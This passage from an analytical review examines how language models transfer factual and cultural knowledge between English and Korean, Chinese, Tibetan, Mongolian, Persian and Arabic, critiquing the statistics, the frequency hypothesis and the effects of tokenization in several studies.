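The standard errors above apply to each accuracy separately. There is a better method for the gap between two runs, because both models answered the same questions. Questions that both models get right or both get wrong don't help us judge which model is better, so only the questions that exactly one model gets right matter.

Let $b$ be the number of questions that only the bridged model answers correctly, and $c$ the number that only the unbridged model answers correctly. The gap in accuracy is $(b-c)/n$. If bridging made no difference, each of these $b+c$ questions would be equally likely to favor either model, like the toss of a fair coin. McNemar's test calculates how often fair tosses would produce a split at least as uneven as the one observed. With enough such questions, a good approximation is

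$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

and a value above 1.96 or below −1.96 would occur by luck less than 5% of the time.

The next table applies the test to two invented outcomes on 598 questions. In both, the bridged model answers 162 questions correctly (27.1%) and the unbridged model answers 144 correctly (24.1%).

| | Models usually agree | Models often disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both runs | 138 | 78 |
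| Right only in the bridged run | 24 | 84 |
| Right only in the unbridged run | 6 | 66 |
| Wrong in both runs | 430 | 370 |
| Gap in accuracy | 3.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Probability of so uneven a split by luck | about 0.001 | about 0.17 |

A split of 24 to 6 between models that usually agree is very unlikely to be due to chance, but a split of 84 to 66 between models that often disagree could easily be. A test that treated the two accuracies as coming from separate sets of questions would give a probability of about 0.23 in both cases, so it would not reveal the strong evidence in the first.

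The size of the gap the experiment could detect therefore depends on how often exactly one model was right. The table below, also calculated from the question counts, gives the smallest gap that would pass the usual 5% significance threshold. The 15% column assumes two fairly similar models, and the 37.5% column assumes two models that guess independently among four options.

| Questions | Number | Smallest gap if exactly one model is right on 15% | Smallest gap if exactly one model is right on 37.5% |
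|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 598 | 3.1 points | 4.9 points |
| Chinese | 328 | 4.2 points | 6.6 points |
| Tibetan | 268 | 4.6 points | 7.3 points |
| Mongolian | 276 | 4.6 points | 7.2 points |
| Mongolian, if the larger count is right | 552 | 3.2 points | 5.1 points |

Accuracy on the Korean questions stays between about 23% and 27%, so the gap between the two models is at most about four points. Whether that gap is statistically significant depends on how often the models disagreed, which Zhang and colleagues do not report. Anyone with both models' answers to each question could quickly test this.

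They did examine individual questions for another purpose, to find facts that had transferred between languages. A fact counted as transferred from English to Korean only if the model answered the English question correctly before its Korean training, the last three checkpoints of the unbridged run all failed the Korean version, and the last three of the bridged run all answered it correctly. Requiring three checkpoints in a row excludes many lucky guesses.

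The three conditions don't exclude a lucky guess that persists. If a model had no relevant knowledge but its guesses stayed the same between checkpoints, the probability of a question meeting all three would be 0.25 × 0.75 × 0.25, or nearly 5%. On 598 questions, that would produce about 28 apparent transfers. Guesses that changed between checkpoints would produce fewer. It would be useful to compare the apparent transfers with the number of questions that met the opposite conditions, with the unbridged run right and the bridged run wrong. Without that number, it is hard to say how many of the apparent transfers were real.

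The experiments agree with one another, which supports the main finding. The bridged run was ahead on English questions for all four cultures. If each result were an independent coin toss, this would happen by luck only once in 16 times, but the results aren't fully independent because all the runs started from the same English model. The bridged runs also did 20% better on average in a separate test on facts about English-speaking celebrities. The parallel sentences therefore probably transferred some knowledge between languages, though the evidence is much weaker for any particular language, especially Korean.

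McNemar's test also can't show whether training again would give the same result. The order of the training text is partly random, and two models trained with the same settings can answer some questions differently. Zhang and colleagues report no repeated runs. At their stated speed of 18 seconds per step on eight A100 chips, one run takes seven and a half hours, so repeating all eight runs four more times would take ten days on the same equipment.

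### Comparing one language with another

Showing that transfer works better into Korean and Chinese than into Tibetan and Mongolian takes more evidence than showing that it works into Korean. A visible gap in Korean but not in Tibetan doesn't establish that the two gaps differ, because noise could be hiding an equally large gap in Tibetan. If 15% of the questions in each language were answered correctly by exactly one model, the Korean and Tibetan gaps would have to differ by about 5.6 points for the difference to be statistically significant at the 5% level. A difference that large is barely possible given the range of the Korean scores.

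Comparing the two directions within Tibetan is easier because the Tibetan and English questions cover the same facts. For each fact, a researcher could score whether bridging helped, hurt or changed nothing in each language, then subtract the Tibetan score from the English one. The average difference would measure the asymmetry. Resampling the facts many times would show how much that average depends on the particular facts tested.

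Even a reliable difference between languages would be hard to explain, because the training text differed as well. For Korean and Chinese, Zhang and colleagues used Wikipedia, which resembles the English training text and often covers the same subjects in the same order. For Tibetan and Mongolian, they used text from *MC²* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2023), collected mainly from hand-picked websites. After cleaning, this text came to 2.2 gigabytes of Tibetan and 970 megabytes of Mongolian in the traditional script. Most of it is news articles, with smaller amounts from government, cultural and other sites.

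A news report about a local festival may mention it without explaining its history, because readers already know it. An encyclopedia article is more likely to state the kind of fact that a cultural test covers. News also differs from English Wikipedia in style and subject matter, so a model may have fewer similarities to use in linking the languages.

The parallel sentences also came from different sources: Lego-MT, a machine translation project, for Korean and Chinese, and a Chinese national data center for Tibetan and Mongolian. Cleaner translations, or sentences on subjects closer to the test, could have made the bridges work better for one pair of languages than for the other.

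These differences affect any comparison between Korean and Tibetan, but not the comparison between bridged and unbridged runs in one language, since both used the same text. Zhang and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to how often the tested facts appear in each body of text, but they varied the language, the kind of text, the source of the translations and the questions all at once. Training the Korean model on Korean news instead of Wikipedia would allow a closer comparison. If its transfer from English then shrank to the Tibetan level, the kind of text would be a likely cause.

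Zhang and colleagues discuss some limits of their design. They needed languages that were unrelated to English and used other scripts, which ruled out many candidates. Writing, checking and translating suitable questions took a lot of human work. They add that architecture and training method can influence transfer, but that both were the same in all their runs. This is good evidence that architecture didn't produce the gap between two runs, but it doesn't show that other models would have the same pattern across languages.

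The researchers describe the model's small size as a compromise between informative results and the amount of computing required, because their experiments involved 16 pretraining settings. Size matters because a model can only transfer knowledge it has learned. If the model scores 34% on the English questions before its Tibetan training, it knows 12% of the facts after correcting for guessing. Transferring all of them would raise its Tibetan score from 25% to 34%, while transferring a third would raise it to 28%.

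A three-point difference on the Tibetan test is eight questions, fewer than the experiment could reliably detect. At the same rate of transfer, a larger model that had learned half of the facts in English would gain 12 or 13 points. The small gap in Tibetan is therefore compatible with either no transfer from English or a moderate rate of transfer from a model that had learned few of the facts in English.

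## Does a fact have to be common in English text to transfer?

Zhang and colleagues explain the uneven transfer with a frequency hypothesis. They propose that a cultural fact transfers more easily to another language when it appears often in the training text of the language the model learned it from.

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) studied models that learn in a single language in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They found that a model assigns a fact a higher probability each time it comes up in training, but loses part of that gain during later training on other text. When a fact comes up often, the gains outweigh the losses in between, but the gain from a single appearance may fade before training ends. Cultural knowledge seems to behave similarly. *From Facts to Folklore* (2025) tested six models on Bengali culture, with terms sorted into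 five groups by popularity, and accuracy generally rose with popularity.

The strongest form of the hypothesis explains transfer by how often a fact is mentioned, without reference to scripts, grammar or translation quality. On this account, each mention strengthens the model's memory of a fact, and a strongly remembered fact survives training on a new language and can be recalled from an unfamiliar cue, such as a question in Tibetan. This would explain why Korean gained more from English than Tibetan did, and why more knowledge transferred from Tibetan to English than from English to Tibetan. It also predicts which individual facts should transfer.

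The hypothesis is about how often text states a fact, not how often the words in it appear, so to test it Zhang and colleagues had to find passages that state the fact. A very common word can even mislead a model. *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (2024) suggests that when an item such as the T-shirt appears far more often in training text than other clothes, a model names it for many cultures, regardless of what people there wear.

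### Counting the facts

They cut long documents in the training text into pieces of at most 5,000 characters, then searched for the 50 most relevant documents for each question. The language model Llama-3.1-70B judged whether each document stated the fact. Cultural density is the number of documents that did, divided by the number in the whole collection.

The table gives the average density for each culture, which is the number of documents per 10 million that state a given fact. The last column is the third divided by the second.

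| Culture | English text | Text in the community's language | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koreans | 2.86 | 5.21 | 1.8 |
| Han Chinese | 2.97 | 2.84 | 0.96 |
| Tibetans | 1.49 | 91.9 | 62 |
| Mongols in China | 1.55 | 37.2 | 24 |

Korean and Chinese cultural facts are about as common in English text as in text in their own languages, and Zhang and colleagues found that they transferred in both directions. Tibetan and Mongolian facts are much more common in their own languages than in English, and they transferred mainly into English. The researchers conclude that this gap in frequency made the transfer mostly one-way.

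For the English, Chinese and Korean counts, the researchers used search models that match passages by meaning. No such models existed for Tibetan and Mongolian, so they used BM25, which matches words. Word matching misses paraphrases, so the Tibetan and Mongolian counts would be too low and the true ratios even higher than reported.

Wrongly accepting documents could matter more than wrongly rejecting them. In the non-English collections, a fact appeared on average in only 2.2 of the 50 documents retrieved. If the judge wrongly accepted one document in 100, then 0.5 of those 2.2 appearances would be errors. The search also returns 50 documents whatever the collection's size, so the same number of errors raises the measured density far more in a small collection than in a large one.

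### Density and exposure

A model learns from the mentions it reads, and density alone does not give their number. Writing $c$ for the average number of documents that state a fact and $N$ for the size of a collection, the ratio in the table is

$$\frac{\text{density in Tibetan}}{\text{density in English}}=\frac{c_{\text{Tibetan}}}{c_{\text{English}}}\times\frac{N_{\text{English}}}{N_{\text{Tibetan}}}$$

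A small collection can therefore have a high density with few mentions. Tibetan text is dense in Tibetan facts largely because there is so little of it. Across all questions, the average fact appeared in 4.2 English documents and 2.2 documents in the community's language.

The amount of training data in each language allows a rough estimate of how often each fact appeared in training. The model was trained on about 5 billion tokens of English and 375 million tokens of monolingual Tibetan, a 13-fold difference. Tibetan also takes about five times as many tokens as English for the same content, judging by the average question (91 tokens against 18). The English data therefore held nearly 70 times as much content as the Tibetan data, which slightly more than cancels the 62-fold difference in density. By this estimate, the average Tibetan fact appeared about as often in English as in Tibetan.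 The average Mongolian fact appeared about three times as often in English as in Mongolian, and the average Korean fact about nine times as often in English as in Korean.

The estimate assumes one pass through English Wikipedia and similar amounts of content per document in each collection, and it leaves out the parallel sentences. Even so, counting exposures changes what the hypothesis predicts. Tibetan facts should transfer about equally in both directions and Korean facts mainly out of English, which does not match the reported results. A defender of the hypothesis could reply that the model was trained on the Tibetan text last and had less time to forget it. But then transfer would depend on how recently the model saw a fact as well as how often.

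### The facts that moved

Zhang and colleagues also looked at individual facts. For transfer out of English, they used the strict criterion described earlier. For transfer into English, a fact counted only if the model failed the English question before the new training, the last three checkpoints of the unbridged run answered correctly in the community's language, and the last three checkpoints of the bridged run answered correctly in English.

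| Direction | Average documents stating a transferred fact | Average for all facts |
|---|---|---|
| Out of English | 9.0 in English | 4.2 in English |
| Into English | 4.7 in the other language | 2.2 in the other language |

In both directions, the facts that transferred were about twice as common in their source language as the average fact. This supports the hypothesis better than the densities do, because it compares facts within the same collections.

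But this is the wrong comparison group for a claim about transfer. A fact could count as transferred from English only if the model first got it right in English, and models tend to learn common facts better. The transferred facts would therefore be more common than average even if further mentions did nothing to help a fact transfer once the model had learned it. A better comparison would be with facts the model knew in English but could not use in the other language. If those also averaged about nine documents, frequency would affect learning but not transfer.

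Zhang and colleagues give neither the number of transferred facts nor the spread of the counts. If there were 20 transferred facts, one that reached the search limit of 50 documents would raise the average by more than two. The models' English accuracy stayed between about 31% and 38%, so most of their correct English answers were probably lucky guesses. Facts that met the criterion by luck would pull the average of 9.0 down toward 4.2, so the real difference could be larger than the reported one.

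### Korean and Tibetan compared

The hypothesis can explain why English helped Korean more than Tibetan only by how common the facts are in English text. Tibetan facts are 52% as dense there as Korean ones. If the average of 4.2 covers all the questions, a Korean fact appears in about five English documents and a Tibetan one in two or three. The 62-fold ratio is between Tibetan and English, so it doesn't bear directly on this difference.

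A twofold difference in frequency might be enough, because the English model was small and each fact appeared only a few times in its training text. Two or three extra mentions could determine whether it learned the fact. Chinese and Mongolian also fit the pattern, with English densities close to those of Korean and Tibetan respectively. But with only four cultures that fall into two pairs, the comparison cannot separate the effect of frequency from the other differences between the pairs, including the kind of training text and the source of the translations.

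The abundance of Tibetan facts in Tibetan text could reduce the measured transfer in another way. If the model has already learned a fact from Tibetan, both the bridged and the unbridged run answer correctly, and English has nothing to add. Let $e$ be the share of questions that English could answer and $n$ the share the model has already learned from Tibetan. If the two are independent, the bridge adds

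$$e(1-n)$$

With $e=0.10$, the gain is 10 points when $n=0$ and 5 points when $n=0.5$. In this experiment, however, $n$ was small. Plotted accuracy was at most about 32% in Tibetan and 40% in Mongolian, or 9% and 20% of the facts after correction for guessing. Overlap of this size would hide only a tenth to a fifth of the transfer, though it could hide more if the few facts the model had learned from Tibetan were the same famous ones it knew from English. Overlap should matter more in larger models, which learn more from each language.

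The test on English-speaking celebrities raises a different difficulty. Zhang and colleagues chose 1,000 people from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States who had an English Wikipedia page but none in the other four languages. They wrote 3,073 questions about these people's birthplaces, occupations and similar details. They count the bridged runs' 20% advantage as support for their hypothesis because the facts appear more often in English than in the other languages.

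People with so little coverage elsewhere are probably not prominent in English either, and many of these facts may appear in only one or two articles. If so, rare facts transferred well. The questions kept names and answers in their English spelling, even inside a Chinese or Tibetan sentence, so the model could match the tokens it had learned. Shared spelling is therefore another possible explanation for the transfer, because it may let a model transfer facts that are not common in English text.

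### Common facts in a larger model

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, studied frequency in a much larger model, OLMo-7B, whose training text and many checkpoints are public. They asked it 1,197 questions from KLAR in 12 languages, including Korean and Chinese but not Tibetan or Mongolian. They estimated a fact's frequency by counting the documents in the question's language that contain both the fact's subject and its answer, such as "France" and "Paris".

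After 1.7 trillion tokens of training, the probability of a correct answer rose almost linearly with the logarithm of frequency (correlation 0.93), so going from 10 documents to 100 helped about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. This correlation is for facts grouped by frequency, and doesn't show that frequency predicts individual answers as well.

Liu and colleagues tested a simple rule on individual answers. The rule predicts that the model recalls every fact above a certain frequency and none below it. For each language, they chose the cutoff that gave the most correct predictions. The next table uses their counts after they removed facts whose names match another language's spelling. Its last column shows how often the same prediction for every fact, either "recalled" or "not recalled", would be correct.

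| Language | Facts | Recalled | Recalled and above the cutoff | Accuracy of the frequency rule | Accuracy of one prediction for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 914 | 747 | 740 | 82.2% | 81.7% |
| Spanish | 933 | 497 | 391 | 58.5% | 53.3% |
| Chinese | 1,192 | 313 | 17 | 74.6% | 73.7% |
| Korean | 1,196 | 239 | 1 | 80.1% | 80.0% |

Liu and colleagues describe the rule as a strong predictor for many languages. In Korean, though, it gets only one more fact right than predicting "not recalled" for every fact. The model recalled 239 facts in Korean, and 238 of them were below the cutoff of 402 documents. So a fact doesn't have to be common in Korean text for the model to recall it in Korean.

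The researchers attribute most of the rare facts that the model recalled to transfer from English. As evidence, they found that the model's internal representations of a question in the two languages were more alike for rare facts it answered correctly than for rare facts it got wrong. However, many of the correct answers involve relations with few possible answers, such as a country's continent or a person's religion. A model can often guess these, so fewer facts may have transferred than this suggests.

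Almost all the facts in this test are common in English. Of the 914 in the table, 896 appear in at least 108 documents. The model recalled 82% of the English set and 20% of the Korean set. So even if a fact is common in English, a model may not be able to use it in Korean, even a model 14 times the size of Zhang and colleagues' models. Liu and colleagues note that showing cause and effect would require changing the training text, which they did not do.

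### Removing facts from Persian text

Oji and colleagues made such a change. They took an English model with 572 million parameters, trained on 187 billion tokens of English and code, and trained it further on 60.5 billion tokens of Persian. They mixed in about 12% as much English and code to limit forgetting. They used no parallel sentences, so any link between the languages had to form without them.

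They selected 500 facts, of which 386 were general and 114 were about people and things from the Persian-speaking world. They trained the same English model on several versions of the Persian text. For the strictest version, they deleted every sentence that named the subject of a fact. To test the fact that Albert Einstein died in Princeton, for example, they removed every Persian sentence that named Einstein, so a correct answer in Persian has to come from English or from a guess.

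Deleting so many sentences also leaves less Persian to learn from, so as a control, the researchers deleted a similar amount of text at random but kept every sentence that named a subject or an answer. The results below are for hard distractors, which are wrong answers close to the right one. The transfer score again covers only facts the model got right in English.

| Persian training text | Text removed | Persian accuracy | Transfer score | Persian accuracy where English was wrong |
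|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (English model) | – | 26.0% | 27.5% | 24.1% |
| Complete | 0% | 46.6% | 59.7% | 32.1% |
| No sentence with both subject and answer | 0.61% | 40.0% | 48.9% | 30.1% |
| No sentence with the subject | 8.50% | 32.4% | 39.9% | 24.4% |
| Neutral sentences in place of those with the subject | 8.09% | 28.0% | 35.6% | 19.7% |
| Random sentences removed | 7.79% | 47.2% | 61.6% | 30.1% |

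Random deletion did no harm, so the fall from 46.6% to 32.4% comes from the loss of the facts. Deleting only the sentences that contain both subject and answer did not fully remove the facts. Of the facts the model had failed in English, it still got 30.1% right in Persian, probably because a document can name Einstein in one sentence and Princeton in the next. When the subject was removed entirely, that figure fell to the level of the model without any Persian training.

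The best available estimate of transfer comes from the model trained without any Persian sentences about the subject. Its transfer score was 39.9%, compared with 27.5% before it had learned any Persian. If 27.5% is counted as the rate of lucky answers, about one in six of the facts it got right in English had become usable in Persian. The model trained on the complete text scored 59.7%, so anyone who simply compared the two languages would have credited English with much that the model had learned from Persian.

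The neutral sentences kept the subject's name in the Persian text but gave no relevant information about it. Accuracy fell, even though familiarity with the name might have been expected to help. Oji and colleagues suggest that repeated mentions without relevant information gave the model a shallow representation of the subject in Persian. The effect is uncertain because it reversed when they put the test in question-and-answer form.

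### Frequency in the Persian study

Among facts that the model got right in English, transfer rose with how often the subject was mentioned in the English text. For subjects with fewer than 1,000 mentions, Persian accuracy stayed near that of the model trained without Persian. For those with 100,000 to 10 million mentions, it reached 46% to 51%. Accuracy rose by roughly seven points for each tenfold increase in mentions, so doubling the mentions would add only about two points. If the same slope held for Zhang and colleagues' models, the twofold difference in how often Korean and Tibetan facts appear in English would explain only a small gap in transfer. However, their models were trained on far less English, and their slope may be steeper.

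Persian-related facts test cultural knowledge in the narrower sense. Their subjects are as common in Persian as those of general facts but much rarer in English. The next table shows the model trained without any Persian sentences about the subjects. The fact counts in the table's fifth and sixth rows are calculated from the percentages.

| | General facts | Persian-related facts |
|---|---|---|
| Number of facts | 386 | 114 |
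| Median mentions of the subject in English | 196,000 | 284 |
| Median mentions of the subject in the full Persian text | 35,000 | 40,000 |
| Right in English | 60.6% | 21.1% |
| Facts right in English | 234 | 24 |
| Of these, right in Persian | 97 (41.5%) | 6 (25.0%) |
| Transfer score with random distractors | 48.7% | 55.2% |

The difference between 41.5% and 25.0% is weak evidence for the frequency hypothesis because the second figure comes from only 24 facts. With six correct answers out of 24, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 45%. If the two groups had the same true rate, a difference this large would still arise by chance about 12% of the time.

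A more basic problem with the 24 facts is that each question had five options, so guessing alone would produce about 23 correct English answers out of 114. The model may have known hardly any of the Persian-related facts in English, which would leave almost nothing to transfer. The result shows that facts rare in English text are hard to learn from it, but it can't show how well a model would transfer a rare fact it had learned.

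The same problem affects the finding that transfer rises with frequency. A large share of the correct English answers about rare subjects are lucky guesses, which don't make a correct answer in Persian more likely, while most correct answers about common subjects reflect knowledge. The transfer score would therefore rise with frequency even if the model transferred every fact it knew to Persian equally well.

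The kind of fact also changes with frequency. General facts include the capitals and continents of countries, which have familiar wordings and, for continents, only six possible answers. With the subjects removed, Persian accuracy was 48% on one set of questions about capitals and 52% on continents. For places of death, accuracy was near chance even when the model had read the complete Persian text. Oji and colleagues changed how often facts appeared in Persian but used the same English model throughout, so their evidence on English frequency is correlational, unlike their evidence on the effect of Persian text.

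The order of the two groups reversed when the distractors were drawn at random from facts of the same type, because a Persian name often gave away the answer. With these random distractors, even the model without Persian training scored higher on Persian-related facts (44.2%) than on general ones (31.8%). With hard distractors, it scored nearly the same on both, at 29.2% and 27.4%.

The Tibetan and Mongolian questions may contain similar clues where their wrong answers describe other ethnic groups.

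### Necessary for learning, insufficient for transfer

To transfer, a fact must appear in English text often enough for the model to learn it. The Persian results suggest that models learn little about subjects that English text rarely names. The number of mentions needed depends on the model and the fact, and the celebrity test suggests that a few can be enough when names keep their spelling across languages. There is much weaker evidence that more mentions still help transfer once the model has learned the fact in English.

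Frequency might also affect recall more than storage. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) found that leading models had stored rare facts almost as often as popular ones, but their recall of rare facts was often more than 25 percentage points lower. A large model could therefore store a rare Tibetan fact and still fail to recall it when asked in Tibetan.

Facts that are common in English text often fail to transfer. In the range from 1 million to 10 million English mentions, Oji and colleagues' model got 51% of the facts it knew in English right in Persian without Persian sentences about the subject, and 82% with them. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) controlled frequency by inserting invented facts into English and Arabic training text up to 1,000 times. In a model with 360 million parameters,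 reading a fact once in the other language helped 0.9% as much as reading it once in the language of the question, so 1,000 English mentions would help about as much as nine Arabic ones when the question is in Arabic. At seven billion parameters, the figure was 5.9%, equivalent to 59 Arabic mentions.

Gaber and colleagues gave their models no parallel documents, so the rate could be better where translations link the languages. Still, if English Wikipedia mentions a Tibetan custom two or three times, more English articles about it would probably help a model answer in English long before they made much difference in Tibetan.

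## Does a different script block the transfer?

A different script might keep some knowledge from passing between languages, but it cannot explain why Korean and Chinese gained more from English than Tibetan and traditional Mongolian did. There is good evidence that models share facts poorly between languages that have no tokens in common. English and Arabic have no letters in common, and in the experiments of Gaber and colleagues, learning a fact in one did very little to help models answer questions in the other. But none of the other four languages shares tokens with English either, and they differ far more in how finely the tokenizer splits their text.

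### How a script reaches the model

A model receives text as numbers, not as the shapes of letters. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens and replaces each one with its number in a fixed vocabulary. For each vocabulary entry, the model learns a list of numbers called an embedding. The English word "barley" and its Tibetan equivalent, *nas*, have separate entries with separate embeddings. The token numbers don't indicate that the two words mean the same thing, so the model has to learn this from how people use them.

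Languages with a common script share some tokens. The name "Mozart" has the same tokens in English, Spanish and Indonesian, so what the model learns about Mozart in one language is available in the others. In Korean or Tibetan script, the name has different tokens, and the model has to learn that they refer to the same person.

Scripts also differ in how many pieces a word breaks into. Engineers usually build a vocabulary from the most frequent pieces in a sample of text, so a language that barely appears in it gets few entries. When a character has no entry, many tokenizers fall back on bytes, the small units in which computers store text. A Tibetan letter takes three bytes, so without any Tibetan entries the two letters of *nas* would become six tokens. The first byte is the same for every Tibetan letter, so it helps the model very little.

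*How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) compares three current tokenizers on 33 languages and finds that bytes from split characters make up between 0.003% and 45% of all tokens, depending on the script. Two of the three split every Lao and Burmese character into bytes. Another tokenizer can handle the same text much better, so the problem comes from how the vocabulary was chosen, not from the language. The survey *Towards the Roof of the World* (2026) calls the problem unresolved for Tibetan and cites a sentence that takes 27 tokens in English and at least 100 in Tibetan.

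### How much text fits in the same number of tokens

Zhang and colleagues used 750 million tokens for each language, but the amount of content in those tokens varied widely, as the average number of tokens in their test questions shows. The last two columns of the table contain estimates, based on these averages, of how many million tokens the same content would fill in English. The estimates assume that the training text splits into tokens as the questions do.

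| Language | Tokens per question | Tokens in the English version | Content of monolingual text | Content of parallel sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 20.5 | 16.3 | 298 | 166 |
| Chinese | 17.3 | 22.8 | 494 | 213 |
| Tibetan | 91.3 | 18.0 | 74 | 62 |
| Mongolian | 111.6 | 19.7 | 66 | 56 |

By this estimate, the Korean model was trained on about four times as much monolingual content as the Tibetan one, and its parallel sentences covered almost three times as much content. A model with fewer translated sentences has fewer chances to connect "barley" with *nas*. The smaller gap between the bridged and unbridged runs in Tibetan could therefore come partly from having less parallel text.

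Training every model on the same number of tokens is a sensible way to equalize compute, but it doesn't equalize how much content the models see in each language. A fair comparison would match the content, for example by giving every model the same number of translated sentences.

### Measuring what a fact in another language is worth

Gaber and colleagues studied the effect of separate tokens without this complication. They trained one tokenizer for each pair of languages on equal numbers of documents, so neither language was short of vocabulary. They used 2,048 invented facts, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles.

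For each fact, a language model wrote 200 to 300 short documents in each language, such as advertisements, news items and forum replies. The researchers divided the facts into 16 groups, one for each combination of 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 insertions in each of the two languages. Afterwards they tested each fact with five multiple-choice questions per language. The invented names had different spellings in the two scripts, so no shared name could give the answer away.

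For questions in language $A$, they then fitted the equation

$$\text{accuracy}_A=\alpha+\beta_A N_A+\beta_B N_B$$

where $N_A$ and $N_B$ are the numbers of times the fact appeared in the two languages. The coefficient $\beta_A$ is the gain in accuracy from one appearance in the language of the question, and $\beta_B$ the gain from one appearance in the other language. Their cross-lingual equivalence score compares the two:

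$$\text{equivalence}_{B\to A}=100\times\frac{\beta_B}{\beta_A}$$

At the rates found in one English–Arabic model with 360 million parameters, a thousand English appearances would add 49.0 percentage points to accuracy on English questions, and a thousand Arabic appearances would add 0.312 points. An Arabic appearance therefore raised accuracy 0.64% as much as an English one. Averaging this equivalence with the one for Arabic questions gives the 0.9% mentioned earlier. The equivalence for English and Russian was 1.9%.

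The score of 0.9% has a 95% confidence interval from −5.5% to 7.4%, so it is compatible with no transfer or a modest amount. The scores also depend on the equation used to estimate them. Accuracy rises quickly over the first few hundred appearances and then levels off, which a straight line cannot capture. A logarithmic curve fit better, and with it the score for the smaller English–Arabic model fell to 0.15%. The researchers prefer the straight line because the curve's parameters can compensate for one another, which makes its estimate of transfer hard to interpret. Both methods rank the experiments in mostly the same order, so comparisons between experiments are more reliable than the individual percentages.

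Famous facts could still transfer even when the score is very low. In the Persian experiment described earlier, the median general subject had 196,000 English mentions. At a rate of 0.9%, these would be equivalent to about 1,800 mentions in Persian. Not every mention states the tested fact, but the number of mentions may help explain how Oji and colleagues found some transfer into Persian without any parallel sentences.

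### Two copies of English

Arabic differs from English in grammar, vocabulary and subject matter as well as script. To remove these differences, Gaber and colleagues trained models on English and a copy of English. Each token in the copy had its own number, as if someone had replaced each piece of a word with a new symbol. The copy kept the original's grammar, spelling patterns and token splits.

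The model still did not share facts between the two copies. The equivalence score was −2.6% with 360 million parameters and −1.5% with seven billion, and the researchers treat such small negative scores as zero. When both copies contained the same documents, apart from the inserted facts, the score was −0.1%. Separate tokens were therefore enough to prevent transfer, even without any difference in language or text.

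The model had learned much the same structure for both copies. The embeddings of related words were arranged similarly in each, and a single mathematical transformation could align many of the matching words. But without that transformation, the embedding of "barley" in one copy was no closer to "barley" in the other than chance would predict. A model can thus develop similar internal structures for similar languages without ever linking them.

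The researchers next forced matching tokens to share part of their embeddings. Sharing 20% of the numbers in each embedding raised the score only to 8.6%, while sharing half raised it to 82.7%. They also trained a model in which matching tokens started with identical embeddings that could then change freely. That model scored 78.6%, because some of the matching embeddings gradually diverged during training.

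Sharing even a few complete tokens worked well. The score reached 59.9% when the two copies shared the most frequent 2% of the vocabulary, which made up half of the running text. A few common words could serve as fixed points that helped the model match the rest.

Mixing the copies within documents, by replacing some words with their counterparts, also worked. With heavy mixing in 60% of documents, the score was 71.8%. The mixing put both kinds of token in the same context, much as the bridged runs of Zhang and colleagues put a sentence next to its translation. Knowledge can therefore transfer between separate tokens if the training text shows which ones belong together. However, similar mixing of English and Arabic reached only 2.2%, so the links are much harder to form between two real languages.

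### Writing Arabic with English tokens

If separate tokens are the problem, giving two languages the same tokens should help. Gaber and colleagues replaced Arabic words with English translations from a dictionary but kept the Arabic word order and grammar. One sentence reads "failed the languages the disjoint in sharing the knowledge". The dictionary covered 99.7% of the words in the text, and the researchers spelled the others in Latin letters. They added numbers after some English words to distinguish Arabic words with the same translation, so a program could turn the text back into Arabic.

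This word-by-word mapping raised the English–Arabic score from 0.9% to 12.6%, a gain of 11.7 points in a paired comparison by fact (95% interval, 7.5 to 16.1). At seven billion parameters, the score rose from 5.9% to 12.5%.

The improvement could have come simply from using the same set of tokens, whatever they meant. To test this, the researchers shuffled the dictionary so that it paired each Arabic word with an unrelated English one. In another version, they transliterated the whole Arabic text into Latin letters.

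| Form of the second language | Arabic | Russian |
|---|---|---|
| Its own script | 0.9% | 1.9% |
| Each word replaced by its English translation | 12.6% | 23.3% |
| Each word replaced by an unrelated English word | 3.0% | 3.6% |
| Arabic words spelled in Latin letters | −0.3% | – |

Only the correct translations made a clear difference. Sharing an alphabet did not clearly help with Arabic and English, presumably because they have few words that look alike and mean the same thing. The obstacle is therefore the lack of tokens with a common meaning, rather than the script itself. For example, a Tibetan text in Latin letters would still use *nas* for "barley".

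Full mapping also left most of the gap in place. A score of 100% would mean that a fact was worth as much in one language as in the other. Partial sharing was much less effective than it had been between the two copies of English, as this table shows.

| Share of each embedding in common | Two copies of English | English and mapped Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8.6% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 82.7% | 1.7% |
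| 90% | 95.8% | 9.6% |
| 100% | 100% | 12.6% |

The remaining gap may come from real differences between the languages or from crude translations. A dictionary that translates each word the same way everywhere will often give the wrong meaning. With a logarithmic curve, mapped Arabic scores 0.49% instead of 12.6%, though that is still about three times the score for Arabic in its own script. The researchers trained each version only once, so their intervals don't include variation between training runs.

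With the mapping, facts passed more easily from Arabic to English (17.9%) than from English to Arabic (7.3%). Zhang and colleagues found a similar asymmetry for Tibetan and Mongolian. Gaber and colleagues attribute the Arabic-English asymmetry to the mapping, which uses only English tokens and leaves many of them out. The Tibetan and Mongolian models used no such mapping, so their asymmetry must have another cause.

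### Invented facts and cultural facts

An invented company that sells silver-plated bicycles has no connection to anything else in the training text, while a fact about a Tibetan custom such as eating tsampa is connected to barley, roasting, tea and farming at high altitude. These familiar words could give a model several ways to transfer the fact between languages. Guo and colleagues warn that invented facts may fit too poorly with a model's existing knowledge to transfer well, or may even conflict with it.

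In one test on recent films, songs and sports matches, when models with seven to nine billion parameters answered a question correctly in the language of the new documents, they also answered it correctly in another language 57% to 75% of the time on average. A random guess would be right 25% of the time. The languages were English, French, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese, and transfer depended strongly on how closely related they were.

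These rates look far better than those of Gaber and colleagues, but the models had already been trained on huge amounts of multilingual text before learning the new facts. The averages also combine close pairs such as French and Spanish with distant ones such as English and Japanese. The results suggest that a well-trained model can carry new facts between languages more easily than a small one trained from scratch, but they don't show how well transfer would work for Tibetan.

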